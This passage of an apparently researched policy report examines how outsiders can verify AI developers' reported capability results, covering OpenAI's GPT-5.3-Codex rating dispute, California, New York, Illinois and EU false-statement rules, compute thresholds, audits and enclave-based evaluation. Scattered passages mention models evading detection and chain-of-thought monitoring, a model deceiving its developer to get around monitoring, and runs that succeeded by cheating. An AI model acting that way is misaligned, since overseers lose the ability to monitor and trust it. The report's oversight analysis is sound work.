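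OpenAI's different treatment of uncertainty in the two areas is hard to justify. In cybersecurity, it had three evaluations with thresholds, and it assumed that the model had High capability because it could not rule that out. Its autonomy tests were worse, yet it assumed that the model lacked the capability because it had no evidence of it. The model had passed every cybersecurity threshold, which OpenAI could cite as a positive reason for caution, but without a robust threshold for autonomy, it is unclear what result would have prompted the same caution there.

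The evidence in the card is thus too weak to show whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI's defense depended on the model lacking it. The Midas Project's argument held either way, since on its reading of the framework autonomy was irrelevant.

### What only internal records could show

Readers could use the framework and the system card to confirm the High rating, see that OpenAI thought its monitoring inadequate for a safeguards report, and compare the two readings of the clause. They could also see that OpenAI based its conclusion about autonomy on proxies whose results it had not given.

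The outside trackers could not find out what the drafters meant in April 2025. Early drafts and emails might show whether anyone had discussed an autonomy condition before OpenAI needed one. Other records would show how widely staff were using the model, how it scored on the proxies, and whether the Safety Advisory Group considered the misalignment clause before the release or only afterward. Some of these records should exist, because OpenAI promises in its framework to document reports to the group and the group's decisions and reasoning.

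A regulator with all of this could probably decide whether OpenAI had sincerely believed its own reading. It still might not learn whether the model had long-range autonomy, because documents can't replace the missing test for it.

California's attorney general can enforce SB 53. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. An investigation could therefore have begun and ended without the public knowing.

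### How OpenAI changed its commitments

In the February card, OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the *Preparedness Framework*. On May 28 it instead published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its official framework under the California law and does not contain the disputed clause. According to OpenAI (2026), the *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis of the company's approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

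The new document covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. It has three tiers for loss of control. A model at the second tier has roughly the impact of an expert human on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people monitoring its chain of thought. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement, and ties no specific safeguard to any of them. OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

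That leaves outside trackers with much less they can check. The February complaint was possible because OpenAI had linked a specific rating to a specific safeguard. If a similar model were released now, a critic relying on the new document would have to show that OpenAI's mitigations were not appropriate, which would require OpenAI's internal evidence. Outsiders can still check some of the document's promises, such as the promise to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

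The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability gave OpenAI stronger reasons to revise its rules for internal use. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* by August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company's monitoring had not covered every run, in training or elsewhere, in which models used tools.

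This is compatible with the February card, in which OpenAI described monitoring "all internal Codex usage using standard scaffolds". That statement covered only one product, used in the standard way. But someone who remembered only that OpenAI monitored its internal models would have had a false impression for six months.

OpenAI's new rules are stricter and more specific. They require monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools in any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules don't depend on a finding of long-range autonomy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, says the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

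### What a tracker cannot catch

This kind of check can miss a false number. Suppose a faulty grader had given GPT-5.3-Codex two passes in Cyber Range that it hadn't earned. The percentage would still match the table, and nothing in the framework would contradict either. A reader can confirm that 12 out of 15 is 80%, and can notice that GPT-5.2 Thinking has no result for four of the scenarios, which its score of 47% counts as failures. (It passed seven of the 11 for which the card gives a result, or 64%.) But they would need the logs to check whether a model really passed a scenario.

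Trackers are much better at catching late or missing reports, commitments that a company has quietly changed, and documents that contradict each other. They can work quickly, cover many companies, and have no relationship with a developer to protect. They might well have noticed that Altman said the model "hits" High while the card called the rating precautionary, but they could not have found the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey.

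Ratings also tend to reward disclosure more than accuracy. If two companies publish equally detailed evaluation results and one set is wrong, a rater who has only the documents will give both companies the same credit. The Future of Life Institute's index partly allows for this by giving credit for outside testing and for independent review of a company's evaluations, but a company can earn credit for a review even if the reviewer had little access.

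A tracker that looks for broken promises can give companies a reason to disclose less. OpenAI had admitted that its framework was ambiguous, its autonomy tests were not robust and its monitoring was inadequate for a safeguards report. Each admission made the Midas Project's case easier to argue.

AI Lab Watch asks for more useful disclosures. On security, for example, it wanted transparent external audits or, failing that, specific statements, such as that competent testers had tried a named attack and failed. It would give little credit for a vague assurance of good security. It also criticized OpenAI for treating its test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities without adding a safety buffer for what better elicitation might reveal. The May framework does mention "appropriate safety margins", but OpenAI doesn't give their size.

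Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires very little, since a company may choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, so long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. On this view, OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding the words about autonomy to its framework before it released the model. The change would have drawn criticism over whether the rule was good enough, but no one would have needed to ask whether OpenAI had broken it.

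## Penalties for false statements in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

SB 53's ban on false statements, which took effect in California in January 2026, is the part of the law most directly relevant to test results. New York and Illinois have copied it almost word for word, and the EU has a narrower rule with much larger fines. How much these rules improve the accuracy of reported autonomy results depends on which kinds of misreporting they cover and whether anyone would detect it.

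### The California rule

SB 53 bans two kinds of "materially false or misleading statement", according to the copy of the law in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online collection of AI legislation. Frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, may not make such statements about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. Large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, also may not make such statements about how they implement or comply with their own frameworks.

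Neither ban covers a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. The developer must meet both conditions, so the exception doesn't protect an unreasonable statement it believed or a plausible one it knew was false.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

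The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk may not cover some autonomy results. The legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Automated AI research isn't on the list, so a developer that misreported an evaluation of it could argue that its statement wasn't about catastrophic risk.

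The ban on false statements about the framework is a better fit. Many frameworks contain a threshold for automated research, and a company that reports that a model falls below that threshold is describing how it applied its framework.

A large developer can also face a penalty for failing to follow its framework or publish a compliant document, and the good-faith exception doesn't cover either failure. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report.

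### Confidential summaries and whistleblowers

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. For models that a company never releases, they may be the only regular information the state gets.

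The ban on false statements has no exemption for confidential filings, so a misleading summary would break the law just as a misleading system card would. But the public can't request the summaries, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to other agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries, so it is unclear whether the attorney general would ever compare a summary with the matching system card. Such a comparison could be useful, because the public version of Anthropic's August risk report gave a more reassuring picture of the company's research speed than the private version did. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal-use assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis.

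Employees could often see errors that no outsider can, so it matters whether they can report them safely. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from gagging or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. In a retaliation case, once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must meet the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence" to prove that it would have acted the same way anyway.

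The main weakness is the narrow definition of a covered employee. It includes employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which are the serious accidents a developer has to report. An evaluator on the safety team who notices a missing test run probably qualifies, but an engineer on the training team who sees the same logs may not. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections, and staff of an outside evaluator are not the developer's employees. The section also doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist or to METR.

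SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, so employees not covered by SB 53's own protections still have some protection when they report legal violations. An engineer in that group has less protection when reporting a real danger that breaks no law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was initially quite different from California's law. According to the National Law Review, the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the act, and it protected employees from retaliation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Hochul wanted more specific duties and agreed on amendments that brought the act into line with California's law.

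The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's wording for the ban on false statements and its exception. A prosecutor no longer has to prove that the company knew its statement was false, and the ban now covers statements made anywhere. But the text no longer explicitly mentions omissions or protects employees, who have to rely on other laws.

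Illinois's SB 315 is called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same ban and the same exception. These are the main differences between the three laws:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on false statements in force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
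| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

Some summaries of these laws give effective dates that differ from the statutes. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives July 1, 2027, for New York, but the amended statute gives January 1. The National Law Review says Illinois's requirements for transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection start in 2028, but the statute delays only the framework and audit requirements until then. The other requirements should start on January 1, 2027, when the act as a whole takes effect, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

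During 2027, Illinois prohibits large developers from making false statements about complying with their frameworks, but doesn't yet require them to have one. The ban probably still has some effect, because the act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and large developers already publish those under California's law.

Two of the smaller differences could help someone check a claim. In New York, the office that receives the summaries on internal use may share them with other agencies and has to consider sending them to the attorney general. Illinois requires large developers to publish the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to compare results across models, but it wouldn't ensure that the results are correct. From 2028, Illinois also requires an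 annual independent audit.

### The EU's rule

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect.

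In California, New York and Illinois, a false statement in a system card can itself be a violation. The EU rule applies only if the Commission asks about the matter and the company gives a false answer. The standards of fault are more alike than their wording suggests, because a careless company can be penalized under both the EU's term "negligently" and the states' requirement of reasonableness.

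The Commission is much better able to check an answer than officials in the three states, whose laws give them no right to test a model. It can demand documents, and if they don't settle whether a provider is complying, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A provider that refuses access faces the same maximum fine.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. A company can skip the external testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe in the relevant respect, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. It must justify skipping the testing in the report it sends to the EU's AI Office. The office can then compare the company's results with outside ones, or at least see why there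 are none. The public may see only a summary of that report.

### Four ways to report a model as below the threshold

A hypothetical large developer has a test of 50 long research tasks. Under its framework, a model that solves at least 60% of them may be capable of automating AI research. The developer releases a new frontier model and reports in its system card that the model is below this threshold. That report could be flawed in several ways.

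Suppose the model solved 31 tasks (62%), but a faulty script counted 28 (56%), so the reported score is false. None of the state laws defines "material", but courts in other fields usually ask whether a reasonable person would consider the fact important. An error that moves a model across the threshold should count as material, while counting 21 successes instead of 22 probably wouldn't. The good-faith exception would protect the company if the script had gone through ordinary checks. It would be hard to invoke if a colleague had already reported the bug, or if the company found the mistake later and kept repeating the claim. The attorney general would most likely learn of the error from an employee or from the company's own correction. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years whatever they redact from their published documents, but has no similar rule for test logs.

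Suppose instead that the count was right but the elicitation was weak. The model solved 25 tasks (50%) with a basic scaffold and a small token budget, but would have solved 33 (66%) with a better scaffold. "The model scored 50%" is true. "The model is below the threshold" is also true if the framework defines the threshold as a score on this test as the company runs it, but false if the framework defines it as an ability, though perhaps nobody at the company knows that. A developer that knew about the better scaffold and avoided it has no good-faith defense, because its report misleads readers about how hard it tried to elicit the model's abilities. A developer that didn't know is probably safe, since competent testers disagree about how much elicitation is enough.

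If the framework promised thorough elicitation, the attorney general could pursue this case more directly by suing over the broken promise, and the good-faith exception would not apply. This liability also gives companies a reason to promise little about elicitation. Users or outside evaluators might reveal the breach after the model's release by getting much better results from it on public tasks, but they could not do so on a private set of 50 tasks.

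In the third version, the developer ran the test three times. The model solved 26, 27 and 32 tasks, but the system card reports only the first two runs, with an average of 53%. Every number is accurate, but a reader would assume there were no other runs. The developer could argue that the omission was immaterial because the average of all three runs is 57%, still under the threshold. That argument isn't absurd, but one of the three runs crossed the threshold, and anyone deciding how far to trust a result this close to it would want to know that.

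The company's reason for leaving out the run would probably decide whether the exception applies. Dropping the run may have been good practice if staff had recorded a network failure before anyone saw the score, but if they dropped it because of the score, they weren't acting in good faith. The document might also fail to comply with SB 53, which requires the transparency report to summarize the results of the developer's risk assessments. A subpoena for every log would reveal the run, but the attorney general would need a reason to issue one, and if the run is never mentioned publicly, that reason would have to come from an insider.

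Finally, suppose the company ran the test well, reported all of it, and concluded from a score of 52% that the model "cannot carry out AI research without human help". One test of 50 tasks can't support that conclusion. But if the model can't do it, the statement is true, and there's no violation however poor the reasoning. If the model can, the statement is false and clearly material, but the company will argue that its scientists believed it and based it on a test. The outcome would then depend on evidence of internal doubts, such as a message in which the lead evaluator put the chance that the model could do it at 40%.

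This last fault is the hardest to punish, though anyone who reads the system card can spot it. Leaving out a run because of its score is probably the clearest violation in these examples, but an outsider would see almost no sign of it.

### What a $1 million penalty deters

A simple way to think about deterrence is to compare the expected penalty with the expected gain. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities discover a false statement and win a penalty, *F* the size of the penalty, and *G* what the company gains by the statement. A company that cares only about money is deterred if

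*p* × *F* > *G*

For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, or what it takes in every 17 or 18 hours. The EU's maximum for a company of that size is about 15 times as large, because 3% of €500 million is exactly the €15 million minimum for the cap. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU maximum is $1.5 billion, and the Californian penalty is still $1 million. These are the expected penalties, treating a euro as a dollar for simplicity:

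| Chance of a penalty | California, any large developer | EU, $500 million in revenue | EU, $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $150,000 | $15 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $1.5 million | $150 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $7.5 million | $750 million |

The gain from a false report is harder to estimate. Suppose an honest report would have delayed a release by a month and cost the company 5% of that month's revenue. For the smaller company, that is about $2.1 million, so California's penalty would not deter it even if it were certain to be fined. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if the chance of being fined were above about 14%. For the larger company, the gain is about $208 million. The EU threshold is still about 14%, since the fine and the gain both grow with revenue, but California's penalty is less than half a percent of the gain.

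These figures assume the maximum fine, which a court or the Commission might not impose, but the state penalties are per violation. A company that repeated a false claim in a system card, a risk report and several blog posts might have committed several violations, though the statutes don't specify how to count them. Ten violations could cost up to $10 million in California, and up to $28 million in New York or Illinois if a court treated nine of them as subsequent violations.

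A company also risks more than the fine. A lawsuit would let the attorney general demand internal messages, and a finding that a developer lied about safety could drive away customers and staff. A company that sells shares to the public could also be liable under securities law. These consequences may well deter large developers more than the fine does, but like the fine, they depend on someone discovering the false statement. At a 1% chance of discovery, the total cost would have to exceed $20 billion to outweigh the larger company's gain.

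The ban can also make companies say less. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* suggests that silence is probably the safest course for a company, and worries most about statements that go against prevailing opinion. Companies must still publish the required transparency reports, but they can keep them vague, and vague claims are safer in court and less useful to readers.

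### Models below the computing threshold

The US rules apply only to frontier models, which all three states define as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed that figure and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold is based on the assumption that the most capable models are those with the most training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations.

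The statutes count computation the same way, in nearly identical words. The total includes the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification of an earlier model. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on a base model and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered, even though neither stage would be enough on its own.

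The text doesn't mention computation spent on producing training data. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^25 operations to generate examples with a large model, then 8 × 10^25 to train a new model on them. The two steps total 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but the company could argue that only the 8 × 10^25 count. The same argument would exclude the computation used to train the large model. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Kaplan's figures follow the statutory method, and he added that public estimates of the company's training computation have typically been too high.

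Even if the smaller Claude models fall below the threshold, Anthropic must still have a framework and tell the truth about it. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above 10^26 operations, and Kaplan's "most" suggests that Anthropic has. But it has no legal duty to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold. A false statement about that model's dangers also seems to fall outside the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, because the law defines such a risk as one involving a frontier model. A prosecutor would have to argue that the company had made a false claim about complying with its framework, and the company could reply that the framework the law requires covers only frontier models.

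California's whistleblower section also covers smaller models, because its definition of catastrophic risk refers to foundation models and sets no minimum amount of computation. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore be protected for reporting a danger from a smaller Claude model. Illinois, by contrast, uses its frontier-model definition throughout. General laws against deception still apply, because all three statutes leave other legal duties in place.

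Soon after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that better algorithms could put more capable and riskier models under the threshold. If efficiency triples each year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a developer can match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after that. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year afterward. When it does, it must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered, which outsiders largely can't do when the threshold is based on computation.

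The EU's compute threshold is one tenth of the states'. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the act's recitals include synthetic data generation in the count. The EU's stricter tier would cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but none of the three state laws would. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities.

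### Enforcement so far

The most visible action in California is an investigative subpoena that Attorney General Rob Bonta served on OpenAI at the end of September 2026. It seeks more information about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models, according to the California Department of Justice's press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Earlier that month, Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The press release doesn't mention SB 53 or any system card or autonomy result. It says the department is monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly, so an inquiry into reporting could follow, but the subpoena isn't evidence of one.

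OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information about the incident (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The week before, the company had also disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that the Federal Trade Commission is examining the dangers AI companies' technology may pose to consumers, and that a group of attorneys general from 15 states wants information from OpenAI about the breach. Neither inquiry is publicly known to concern a false test result. Bonta's office would not confirm or deny that it is investigating the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

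The first public investigation understandably began with a break-in. Hugging Face knew that someone had entered its systems, but a misreported score has no victim who would notice it. The subpoena shows that the attorney general can demand a developer's internal records once there is a reason to investigate. If investigators found that OpenAI had described its safeguards inaccurately, they could in principle add a claim under the false-statement ban.

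SB 53 may not have required a company to report even the Hugging Face breach. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on widening the definition to cover loss-of-control incidents like this one in an executive order of September 18, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

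### Whether California can check what companies report

SB 53 is meant to follow a principle of "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describe the idea. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they have most of the expertise, while government bodies get the power to verify their claims. (Several contributors have since moved to organizations with an interest in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.)

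In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that California's law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would have to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law supports this objection. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but the law gives it no right to inspect a company, read its logs or run a test.

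The hypothetical developer with the faulty script might send the office a summary stating that its model is below the threshold. The summary would agree with the system card because both came from the same wrong count. Officials would need the logs and someone able to read them to find the error. Finding weak elicitation would also require the model and evaluators who could get better performance from it than the company did.

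Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California will still have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. They still see the law as a critical first step because it generates evidence for later policy. That is a reasonable defense of the disclosure rules but a less convincing one of the penalties, which can't do much to keep the evidence accurate while officials have so few ways to find out when it is wrong.

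Newsom's September order also asked experts to consider having companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified to standards that an independent organization considers adequate. The experts' November 18 recommendations go further, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They propose that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Such a cap would make accurate autonomy results more important and give companies a stronger motive to understate them.

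## Independent audits of a reported result

An auditor checks a number the developer has published against the company's own records. Unlike retesting the model, which METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, an audit of the logs could find a miscount without running the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classes the audit of a reported result as verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true. It uses "evaluation" to mean measuring the properties of a model or a company, and calls for auditors to do both.

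### Illinois's annual audits

From January 1, 2028, Illinois requires every large frontier developer to hire a third party for an independent audit each year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies.

Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. DLA Piper (2026) says it covers compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks, while Skadden says it covers the Act's obligations generally, plus the developer's internal controls. The statute, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10. That section is titled "Frontier AI framework", but it also requires developers to publish summaries of risk assessments and their results, and bans false statements. A thorough auditor would therefore have to ask whether the published results are accurate.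 A clause on when a federal law can stand in for the Illinois one supports this reading, because it describes equivalent audits as covering a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks".

But the Act doesn't require anyone to recalculate a score or rerun a test. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. An auditor could arguably do all this by confirming that the company ran its assessments, published the summaries on time and has a procedure for checking its numbers. Like the ban on false statements, an audit would cover results on automated AI research mainly through what the developer has said about following its framework.

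The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits matter little for reading a policy, but an auditor who wants to rescore hundreds of transcripts would probably have to do it on the company's machines.

The developer is the only party sure to receive the full report. Within 30 days it must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. The text of the Act doesn't support the National Law Review's statement that the state receives full reports. But the Act does exempt any unredacted copy in officials' possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently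 thought the state might sometimes obtain one.

### Four levels of assurance

The Illinois law does not specify how thorough an audit must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor accepts without verifying. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can still miss |
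|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model, its chain of thought, some internal documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, computing records, safety documents, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
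| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts the company's statements, so a reader who wants to know whether a published score is right gets little help. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report among the earliest audits at this level. (Three METR staff are among the paper's authors.)

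AAL-2 is the lowest level at which the auditor reproduces a sample of the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues think this can reveal carelessness and cherry-picked results, provided the sample is representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. An AAL-4 audit is supposed to work even against a well-resourced company that is trying to cheat. Its methods include taking apart sample chips to look for tampering and paying whistleblowers who report hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues took this standard from arms control and think it may be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

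They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI now and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They guessed early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 if heavy investment began soon, but were uncertain about both.

### Checking "30% of our research tasks"

Suppose a developer has 20 research tasks and gives its model five attempts at each, for 100 runs. Staff discard 20 runs and count 24 successes among the other 80. The system card reports that "the model completed 30% of our research tasks".

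The success rate over all 100 runs is 24% if all 20 discarded runs failed and 44% if they all succeeded. To reach a capability threshold of 40%, the model would need at least 16 successes among the discarded runs.

Whether those runs should count depends on why staff dropped them. A crash before the model started is a good reason, but running out of time usually isn't. An auditor would want to see that staff wrote a rule for discarding runs before they had any results, and that they recorded who dropped each run, when and why. Reading all 20 transcripts is worthwhile, because if staff had dropped six of them improperly, an auditor who read only five chosen at random would have a 13% chance of missing all six.

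The discarded runs might also be every attempt at the four hardest tasks. In that case, the developer's result covers only the other 16 tasks, which are easier than a reader would assume.

An auditor needs six other kinds of record. The examples below keep the 80 counted runs and change one thing at a time:

| Record | What its absence could hide | Effect on the 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of which checkpoint ran | The runs used an earlier, weaker version than the one released | Unknown; the released model might score far higher |
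| Task versions | Ten of the failures were on tasks that a bug had made impossible | 34% (24 of 70) |
| Prompts and tools | Ten runs failed only because a tool was broken | 43% (34 of 80) |
| Computing budget | Eight runs hit the token limit and would have succeeded with more | 40% (32 of 80) |
| Scoring code | The script rejected four correct answers over their formatting | 35% (28 of 80) |
| Transcripts | Six of the successes came from cheating | 23% (18 of 80) |

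The scoring code also determines when a task counts as completed. The developer averaged over the five attempts at each task, but it could have counted a task as completed if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 30% chance of success on every attempt would then complete 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, of the tasks. A model that always solves the same six tasks and never the others would score 30% under either method.

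An auditor can correct a scoring bug from the records alone. But someone has to run the model again to find out what it would have done with more tokens, because the records show only that eight runs hit the limit. Reruns are an imprecise check on the overall success rate, however. If an auditor repeated 20 runs and eight succeeded, the rate would be 40%, but a model with a true rate of exactly 30% would do at least that well 23% of the time.

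The hardest problem is finding unreported runs, but computing records can help. If a developer reports 100 runs and a typical run takes 50 chip-hours, those runs account for about 5,000 chip-hours. If the evaluation team used 6,000, the auditor should ask about the other 1,000.

### Signed logs and secure hardware

All of these records come from the developer, which could have altered them. A signed log makes that harder. Each entry includes a short code, called a hash, that is computed from the previous entry and changes if anything in that entry changes. Someone who later edited the entry for run 37 would have to rewrite every entry after it. If the developer regularly gives the latest hash to an outsider, the outsider could detect the rewriting.

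A log can't reveal a run that staff never entered. It also doesn't show which model weights produced the answers, only that a run took place, as noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the evaluation services of Amazon, Google and OpenAI even signs its results cryptographically.

Secure hardware can tie a result to a particular model. A secure enclave is a sealed environment on a processor that encrypts its own memory, so even the computer's owner can't read what is inside. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software and signs the list of hashes with a key that traces back to the chip. The developer and the evaluator check the signature, compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on, and only then send in the encrypted model and test.

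Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025), that binds hashes of the model, test code and test data to the score, for publication in a public log. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Running the model in the secure enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary AI chip, and produced 1.84 tokens a second. At those rates, the 100 research runs would cost about $58,000 and take one such machine 17 years if each run used 10 million tokens.

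Most of that cost arose because the enclave had no AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave with one to cost about five times as much as ordinary computing. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the AI chip. The certificate would therefore accurately describe a weaker model than the one people use.

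A demonstration with a commercial model followed in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. The evaluators were Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software.

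The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing overhead below 5%, citing an earlier Nvidia article. The legal agreements and code review were a greater burden. The test covered harmful content, not autonomy, and larger models will need clusters of secured chips. Long research tasks may also be harder to run in an enclave, because an agent may need the web and the enclave's software has to restrict what can be sent out.

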